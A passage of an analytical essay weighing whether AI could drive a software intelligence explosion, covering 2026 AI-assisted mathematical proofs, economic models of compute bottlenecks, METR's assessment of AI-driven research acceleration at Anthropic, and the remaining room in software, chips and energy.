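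These were not easy problems that people had neglected. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that proving it requires a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. According to Understanding AI, he had recently suggested that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050. Calling the problems easier than he thought would only be another way of saying that AI had solved them.

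### Did the agents stall in between?

The history of the Riemann proof gives the stall prediction some support. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but had raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's relevant zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Three months later Alpöge had a proof. Better AI models may explain much of the difference, as the apple-picking model would predict.

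But Alpöge's own note, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives a more complicated account. His timeline begins with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October, on a technique named after the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and ends on 16 November. The proof derives from an argument that Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. One AI discovery seems to have helped make a much bigger one possible six weeks later.

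Cunningham and Shetty leave this effect out of their equations, although they mention that human discoveries can open up room for agents. If one discovery makes another easier, and the effect is large enough, agents may keep making progress without a stronger model. A single example doesn't show how common the effect is.

The matrix multiplication result is harder to reconcile with a stall. HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026) quotes a post that gives OpenAI's account, in which "the model" had been working on the lower limit since the October release. If this was the same model throughout, it found one of its most surprising results after seven more weeks of work. But OpenAI may have improved the model in the meantime, and the post does not make clear whether it did.

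Agents had also not made every discovery within their reach. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after OpenAI published its ten August results, two models already on sale proved one of them in an ordinary chat. Anyone who asked the right question could already have obtained the proof. This agrees with the idea that each model can make only a certain range of discoveries, but it contradicts the assumption that users quickly exhaust that range. A field may hold many discoveries that existing AI could make but nobody has yet requested.

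Effort also seems to matter more than the simple model allows. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that one agent answering one prompt produced nearly all of the October results, whereas Navier–Stokes had taken a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. In the apple-picking model, no amount of spending gets an agent to an apple above its reach. If a single three-hour attempt would have failed on Navier–Stokes, spending extended the reach, at least on that problem.

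OpenAI could help answer this. Its model solved roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 problems, but according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company has not released data on the others. If those problems remained unsolved after ten or a hundred times as much computing, that would be much better evidence of a ceiling than anything available from AI research. If more and more of them were solved, the apple-picking model would need to assume that reach grows with effort.

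Two companies reported proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Alpöge had also obtained results similar to OpenAI's on the Poincaré conjecture but chose not to publish them, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), which cites a report in the journal Nature. One would expect near-ties like these if several companies' models reached the same level of ability at about the same time. Rivalry may explain part of the timing, since a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a competitor does.

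### Old tools or new ideas?

A better argument for gap-filling is that AI may have found the proofs only by combining pieces that mathematicians already had.

This seems about right for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said its proof draws on "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but never managed to combine. At first glance, the Riemann proof seemed to him to have completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques.

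According to his note, Alpöge set the direction himself. He combined two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe". One step that amazed him involves theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. To study the primes up to some number X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X such lifts. For primes up to a million, that would mean about a thousand lifts. He seems to have been astonished by the scale on which Claude used this old tool.

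The Poincaré papers also combine old and new ideas. They use a calculation that Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s, and Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford told Nature that the proof contains new ideas and builds partly on his own work. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reports that the Lean version takes a different route from the main paper, so the model found two ways to reach the same conclusion.

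Reliance on earlier work can also cause disputes about credit. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished research. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Human mathematicians had certainly done groundwork for the result. Quanta Magazine describes how Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computers in 2013 to simulate a fluid whose motion might break down under a related set of equations.

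These results still extend the frontier, because nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis or the 9/4 limit before. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and much of their best research connects previously separate ideas. Large gains were evidently still possible in number theory, though it is as mature as any field and Dettmers expected most ideas in a mature field to add little.

AI's reliance on human work matters for its future progress. If AI can only recombine existing human results, its progress will slow once it has tried the promising combinations, but it won't depend on those results if it can build on its own discoveries. The step from OpenAI's October result to the Riemann proof is an early sign that it can, though a human mathematician chose to take that step.

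### Who asks the questions?

People had posed all of these problems, some more than a century ago. A lot of work has already gone into a famous conjecture, because someone had to notice a pattern, state it precisely and persuade others that it mattered. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though he expects that to change fairly soon.

In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published an open letter titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They warned that AI companies were using open problems as a benchmark, and that this could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. By early October, more than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter.

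The Riemann proof is an extreme example of what they feared. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. The situation has already improved a little. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team compressed the 17 million lines of code to about 76,000.

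The medallists make a good point about the purpose of mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI only fills gaps. A proof that nobody understands still establishes something nobody knew. Their point is a stronger objection to the idea that people will use such results to discover more, because mathematicians can't easily build on an argument they can't follow. AI might be able to, in which case the lack of human understanding would slow progress less.

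For self-improvement, the usefulness of a discovery matters more than whether it is understood. Mowshowitz notes that the October method for multiplying matrices is not yet faster than existing methods in any practical case. The method may have extended the frontier of knowledge far without making any AI model cheaper to train.

### Does cheap checking make mathematics a special case?

A mathematical proof is very hard to find but can be easy to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean passes each proof to a small core program, the kernel, which confirms that every step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so an error in one is unlikely to recur in the others. The Lean community needed about a day to verify a proof too long for any person to read.

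When answers are easy to check, a company can make thousands of attempts and keep only those that succeed. A model that is right once in eleven tries would make a poor engineer, but it can transform mathematics if a computer reliably rejects the other ten answers. Even in mathematics, the checking was incomplete. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for only 127 of its 372 solved problems, and the company later withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code.

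Easy checking can't fully explain the progress in mathematics. Lean could check proofs for years before 2026, and AlphaEvolve also worked on problems where a computer could score each attempt, yet its gains were mostly small. The models must have become much better at finding ideas worth checking. But easy checking probably explains why mathematics moved so far ahead of fields where a test takes months or experts disagree about the answer.

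AI research lies somewhere between these extremes. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the Riemann proof, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. *Understanding AI* leaves open the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

A laboratory can measure whether one model predicts text better than another, but the measurement is noisier than a proof check, as the random seeds in Karpathy's experiment show. A change that helps a small model also may not help a large one. Measuring a change can also take far more computing time than checking a proof. Karpathy's agent could try 700 changes in about two days because each trial took five minutes. If each trial had needed a full day on the same equipment, the experiment would have taken almost two years.

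## Would a fixed supply of compute stop the acceleration?

Ideas for improving leading AI models often need much larger tests than the five-minute trials in Karpathy's experiment. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether an idea will work, so they need chips to run experiments. A laboratory can copy its AI researchers but not its chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this compute bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he finds one plausible.

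Suppose a laboratory's staff think of 20 ideas a week, its chips can test 20, and one in 20 works. AI raises the number of ideas to 2,000, but the chips can still test only 20. The AI can still speed up progress if it picks better ideas to test. If one in four of the tested ideas now works, progress is five times as fast. If all of them work, it is 20 times as fast, which is the limit unless the AI finds ideas that bring larger gains or ways to make the tests smaller. As the easy ideas run out, later gains need more tests, and progress slows again.

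### How well can thinking replace chips?

The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between research labour and compute for experiments. A standard formula for research output, with equal weight on the two inputs, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is experimental compute and L is research labour, from people or AI. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L. If both inputs start at 1 and only labour grows, research speeds up as follows:

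| Growth in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 8.3 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | 14 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 16 times | no ceiling | no ceiling |

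In Tadepalli's task model, automating half the research gave a higher ceiling of 4 at σ = 0.5, because people could move from the automated tasks to the others. Chips can't provide a similar gain if they already run experiments all the time, because there is no other work to move them from.

The ceiling limits the speed of research, not how good AI can become. A laboratory at a ceiling of 16 would at first do 16 months of research every month. It would slow down as ideas got harder to find, but it could still surpass everything people and machines had achieved before.

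Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what a runaway would require on fixed chips. In terms of r, the returns to research, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the simplest model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1 divided by the weight on labour. With equal weights, that means above 2.
- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

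The middle condition explains why Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in their Epoch AI essay, thought the relevant value of r might be only a third as large as their estimates. They guessed that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending. If its weight in the formula is two thirds, r has to be above 3. Even with equal weights, r would have to be above 2, and their central estimates for language models and image recognition are both below that. Eth and Davidson guessed that r could be as high as 4 before they allowed for fixed compute, which leaves more room for an explosion.

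### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. In their model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They estimated it at 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes, so a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research.

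They then measured compute by how many experiments it allows at close to the size of a full training run. Suppose a company can run ten such experiments a year. If its research compute grows fivefold by the usual measure, but its best model now takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run only five, so its experimental compute has halved by the new measure.

With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows. The conclusion reverses because training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if labour could not replace these experiments.

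The first version has better data. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were the right model, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and it changed drastically. They also repeated both calculations on parts of the data and with a different method of calculating the price of compute.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-full-size experiments |
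|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling. With equal weights, the ceiling would be over 300 times the starting speed, so the difference might hardly matter for the first few years of an explosion.

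The data are weak. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. The figures for research compute are the weakest. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

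They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second version, because it in effect assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed. It also artificially improves that version's fit to the data, because the calculation uses training compute to help explain research compute, which is defined as a third of training compute. I would not put much weight on either number, but the gap between them shows that the dispute depends on how large the experiments have to be.

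### Davidson's replies

Davidson, writing a few months before that paper came out, first replies that AI researchers could learn from tests that use a smaller and smaller fraction of a laboratory's chips. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility, but show that it makes no difference in the long run if the fraction stays fixed. The fraction would have to keep shrinking, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. This reply could defeat the objection, but only if small tests reliably predict large results, and sometimes they don't.

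AI could also choose its experiments better, design them more carefully and stop failing ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. These are only guesses from a small group, but the TasteVal results also suggest that better research taste can replace a lot of compute. I find this a convincing reason to expect a large initial speed-up, but a less convincing reason to expect endless acceleration, because a laboratory that already avoids nearly all wasted experiments has little left to gain from choosing better.

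A stronger reply is that algorithms can become more efficient. When their efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then double together, so research also doubles in the formula, whatever the value of σ. A runaway would again need only r above 1. As Davidson says, the objection wrongly assumed that an essential input was fixed.

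A sceptic can answer that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the current best. Better algorithms make the compute for the final training run and the compute for experiments go further by the same factor, so the number of near-full-size experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-full-size experiments, yet progress did not slow.

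This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which σ is zero. It is weaker evidence against milder versions, because the number of researchers was growing rapidly and could have offset some of the loss. The shortage may also have been less severe where it mattered, since companies own a growing share of the chips.

Davidson has good reason to doubt that estimates of σ from the rest of the economy apply to AI. Critics at Epoch AI had cited a study of American factories that put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Davidson calculates that this value would cap AI software progress at roughly six times its present speed. Other economic estimates imply caps between 2 and 100 times. These estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise it by orders of magnitude. They also count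 additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. These doubts make σ uncertain in both directions, so they do not by themselves show that it is higher in AI research.

Davidson argues for a higher elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute. He points out that economists find more substitution over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and that fast-thinking AI might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. This seems plausible for plans and code, though the new arrangement would still need testing at the speed of the hardware. Davidson adds that AI could in principle do the arithmetic of an experiment in its head, replacing chips entirely with thinking, but he accepts that this is not feasible in practice. It also would not help on a fixed stock of chips, because the AI runs on chips too.

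Davidson also thinks the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a lab tomorrow, he would expect them to speed up software progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what so much labour could do. The two sides disagree about the ceiling itself, so a sceptic can accept a low one, as Davidson acknowledges.

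His last argument is that the formula treats research as limited by its weakest link, whereas AI may have several independent routes to improvement, only one of which has to stay open. If large experiments are too expensive, researchers can work on the tools around a finished model or have models produce better training data. This is a fair criticism of the formula, but it doesn't show that any of these routes would lead to much improvement, and Ord expected the gains from better tools to run out quickly.

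Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that in this range compute would make little difference at first and a large one later. But the formula suggests the difference starts fairly early. With a thousand times the labour, research goes about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year. He calls the whole note rough, and those odds are very tentative.

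### When small tests mislead

Multi-query attention reduces the memory a language model needs to relate words to one another. It appeared in 2019, and researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a problem. It became very valuable as models grew, and developers built it into large ones such as Google's PaLM. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses it as an example of a compute-dependent advance, one that helps large models much more than small ones, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments might have discarded it.

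Such advances may account for much of past progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a handful of them, and that better data may explain most software progress. Tadepalli's lowest figure for efficiency growth, about 9% a year, excludes the scale-dependent changes.

Suppose a new technique cuts the compute needed for a small model to a half, and for a model a thousand times larger to a tenth. If a company moves from the small size to the large one, the measured saving grows from 2-fold to 10-fold without any new idea. With a fixed stock of chips, the company might never reach the larger size. Estimates of r that credit the full tenfold saving to research would then be too high when applied to a software intelligence explosion.

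This also weakens Davidson's argument based on the past ten years. Algorithms may have kept improving despite fewer near-full-size experiments partly because training runs kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues likewise say that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and they count this as evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues on the separate risk that a shortage of training compute would limit AI's abilities.

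Small tests are more reliable for some purposes than for others. One common measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage.

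But pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Their losses were almost the same, at about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. o1's higher score comes largely from reinforcement learning, so a laboratory that judged ideas by pretraining loss alone would miss some of the most useful ones. This supports Davidson's claim that there is more than one route to better AI, though reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute.

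### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argued that further analysis of old data would not resolve the disagreement. Companies choose their staff and compute together, in response to the same investors and ambitions, so it is hard to tell what either input contributes. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. If researchers with small budgets made nearly as much progress as those with large ones, that would suggest compute is not much of a bottleneck.

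A fuller version would also vary the amount of labour. Some groups could get ten times as many AI researchers, others ten times as many chips, and others both. If σ is low, neither addition will help much without the other. This is easier to test now than when Ho and Whitfill wrote, because an experimenter can run the same AI agent many times on the same problem.

They also wanted tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in larger ones, and of how much software progress is due to better data. If most of that progress came from data, they would think an explosion less likely. The main obstacle is that checking an idea at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model. Few organisations can afford this, and the ones that can afford it have little reason to publish the results.

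METR has since introduced a related measure, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. This "expenditure horizon" puts a dollar figure on how cost-effectively AI agents solve problems, and calculating it requires weighing human labour, compute for experiments and the cost of running the AI against one another. The agents' early results on the nanoGPT speedrun were underwhelming, although newer models might do better. The metric helps decide when an agent is worth its cost, but comparing total costs does not show how well labour can replace compute. I know of no published experiment that varies labour and compute independently at anything near the scale of a leading model.

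### What the laboratories' own experience suggests

Even the share of compute that goes to experiments is hard to measure. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that before the final training run for a named model, companies use compute to test ideas at various sizes, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. Counting those unreleased models as training rather than research gives a much lower figure for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute. A few years of such figures from several companies would let economists replace the fixed ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

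In autumn 2026, METR investigated AI's contribution to research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as seeing no evidence that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would significantly hold back further progress over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding.

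If labour and compute have equal weights and σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of research. Anthropic would already be at that ceiling if AI had doubled its research speed purely by making researchers more productive. A doubling would therefore mean that σ is above 0.5, that labour's weight is more than half, or that extra compute contributed to the speedup.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that extra compute for experiments caused much of it. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional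 to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour becomes four times as productive, progress is about 2.1 times as fast with the same compute, and four times as fast if compute also quadruples.

Tadepalli lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to under 50% by assuming that Anthropic increased its research compute in step with the help it got from AI. He infers this increase from Anthropic's incentives, so figures on the company's spending could easily overturn the result. If he is right, the recent acceleration is weaker evidence of what AI could do on a fixed supply of chips, and rules that limit research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

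Other estimates also assume that a small speed-up in research requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research and development, which is almost exactly what Greenblatt's formula gives. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a higher figure because training compute also contributes to better models. Software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the growth in capabilities, and with equal weights that takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times by now, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. These calculations are sensible for modest speed-ups, but Greenblatt's and Cotra's formulas can't be evidence against a ceiling, because both set σ at 1, which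 amounts to assuming there isn't one.

The size of Anthropic's training runs also affects how tight its compute supply is. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Modest training runs ease the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version, since the number of near-full-size experiments depends on how much research compute there is relative to the size of a full run. If Anthropic's research compute grew while its training runs stayed fairly small, its researchers could test more ideas at close to full size. Chips would then have contributed to the acceleration even though training the models did not require many more of them.

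## How much room is left in software, chips and energy?

In practice, a laboratory can buy more chips, manufacturers keep releasing new designs, and AI may eventually help to design and build them. This growth has to end eventually, because computing takes energy and the Earth receives a limited amount of sunlight. But a limit can prevent a runaway only if AI reaches it early. A limit that AI reaches after doubling its efficiency would prevent an explosion, but one that it reaches after becoming a trillion times as efficient would come too late to prevent an enormous rise. Dettmers therefore has to show that the limits are near, and his evidence comes mostly from chips.

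### Have chips stopped improving?

Dettmers writes that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. In his view, the features manufacturers have added since then each bring a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, faster memory, hardware that moves data in bulk, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers let a chip do more arithmetic with the same circuits, but engineers can shorten them only a few times before they become too imprecise to use.

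Dettmers thinks the underlying problem is memory. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the chip still has to move data to the circuits that use it, and moving data gets less efficient with distance. Memory now fills almost the whole area of a chip. He says a company could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations a second, but could not supply it with data fast enough. He still expects some gains from better memory, from packaging several chips together, and from improving whole racks of chips, though he thinks the rack improvements will run out in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling had one or two years left.

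Dan Fu replies that developers leave much of their chips' capacity unused. Together AI reports his estimate that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. Raising the training figure to 40% would help a laboratory as much as doubling its chips. Fu also argues that models lag behind the hardware. Developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and it was not yet clear what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips could do.

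The low percentages could still fit Dettmers's argument. If the arithmetic circuits are idle because they are waiting for memory, he would predict low use, and better programming can recover only part of the lost time. Even perfect use would give a one-time, fivefold improvement in training. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit for kernels, the low-level programs that run on a chip. If kernels are already 50% efficient, their efficiency can only double. AI may soon achieve much of this gain, which would be useful gap-filling. Fu said on The MAD Podcast that agents had already crossed a threshold in writing kernels, which he regards as some of the hardest programming there is.

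More recent data offer little support for Dettmers's claim about performance per cost. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* puts recent growth in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. If that rate had held since 2018, a dollar would have bought about 17 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2018. Much of the growth may come from the one-off features on Dettmers's list, but if a new one arrives every year or so, buyers will hardly notice the difference from steady progress.

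Better software and hardware have together cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. That is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's view that engineers have largely solved the problem of running models efficiently. But some of the extra computing power of new hardware comes from using more electricity. AI servers drew 11 times as much power for their size in 2025 as in 2020, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

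Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress, but no plateau followed. In 2026 AI solved much harder mathematical problems than before, and the IEA describes its capabilities as improving quickly. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so giant training runs do not seem to have been the main source of progress at Anthropic. Fu was right that AI still had a lot of room to improve, though larger clusters may not have been the main reason. Dettmers could still be right that scaling is nearly over, but its end would then matter less than he supposed. He allows for this in his essay, where he warns that expensive hardware will become a liability if research and software bring larger gains than scale does.

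### Three loops at three speeds

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better software for AI. In the second, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same number of factories makes better chips. In the third, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining raw materials to building factories.

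| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading model | about 50% | 12–13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% | about 5 on Earth |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The last column gives the remaining room in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as extra computing power. If abilities keep rising with effective compute as they have so far, the room in software would allow about four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

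Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. AI companies have direct access to their own work and can generate the data needed to automate it. Much of the knowledge behind chips passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and chip experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, where AI has progressed relatively slowly.

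The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. For software, Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r = 1.2, barely above the threshold of 1. For chips, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically brought about five doublings of computing per dollar. That figure would be lower if the amount of thinking doubled but the laboratory equipment did not, though it would have to fall a long way to reach 1. For production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if they also improve their own design, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. These odds don't account for regulation or conflict.

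Dettmers's argument applies to the second loop. If performance per cost has stalled, the historical figure of five no longer applies, and AI that researched chips would find few improvements. He adds that a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacture or testing of new memory. But the third loop only needs more chips, not better ones, so it could accelerate even if he is right about chip design.

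Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops combined, and at about 90% for all three loops. In one of its scenarios, software rapidly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the hardware loops drive progress later. In another, the first two loops are too weak to accelerate, so progress starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace and then speeds up as robots build more factories, until AI doubles within months. Acceleration could therefore still come after a software explosion fizzled, though the world would have years rather than months to prepare for it.

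### Where the 13 orders of magnitude come from

The software figure comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They compare training an AI model with the learning a person does in a lifetime.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute for GPT-6, extrapolated from earlier GPT models | 10^29 operations |
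| Computation in a human lifetime of learning | 10^24 operations |
| Room to match the brain | 5 orders of magnitude |
| Further room beyond the brain | 4–12 orders |
| Total | 9–17 orders, with a midpoint of 13 |

The first step looks doubtful. The extrapolation assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If Anthropic's models reached comparable ability with 10^26 operations, the gap to the brain is only two orders of magnitude, and the total falls to between 6 and 14. The comparison also assumes that one operation in a model is equivalent to one in a brain, and it leaves out evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before any learning began.

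The fourth step is the weakest, though it supplies eight of the 13 orders and all of the stated range. Davidson and colleagues take it from a forthcoming estimate by Davidson. They give sensible reasons for thinking that software could beat the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, learn much of what they know from poor material, and have to share ideas through language. Evolution also searched blindly and had to build the brain out of living cells. But these reasons don't establish whether the remaining room is four orders or twelve. Forethought's paper gives 13 orders in its summary and 12 in the main text.

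Taken literally, the midpoint implies that a model as good as the imagined GPT-6 could be trained with 10^16 operations, thirteen orders of magnitude fewer than 10^29. At the note's figure of about 10^13 operations per joule for today's chips, that would take 1,000 joules, roughly what an electric kettle uses in half a second. It is hard to believe that any method could teach a model so much with so little computation. The midpoint could still be right if the improvements work only at large scale, making a huge training run far more valuable without making a tiny one sufficient, but nobody can test that today.

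Whether nine or 17 orders of magnitude remain makes little difference to the next few years. If algorithms keep getting about three times as efficient each year, one order of magnitude takes about two years, and six take more than twelve. If AI sped this up tenfold, six would take about 15 months. Just two would cut the compute needed for training to a hundredth. So the case for a large rise depends only on the first few orders of magnitude being there, and the brain is decent evidence that they are.

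Dettmers would deny even that, because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal. But GPT-2 was already a transformer, and developers have since cut the training needed to match it by a factor of 700, mostly by changing things other than the basic architecture, such as the data, the training method and details of the design. So training may still be very wasteful even if the architecture is nearly as good as physics allows.

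### How far could chips go?

Davidson and colleagues measure chip efficiency in operations per joule of energy. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip could improve about 200-fold, or a little over two orders of magnitude. The rest of the six orders of magnitude depends on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires a computer to use to erase one bit of information. At that limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, rounded up to 10 here to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times what today's chips achieve. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

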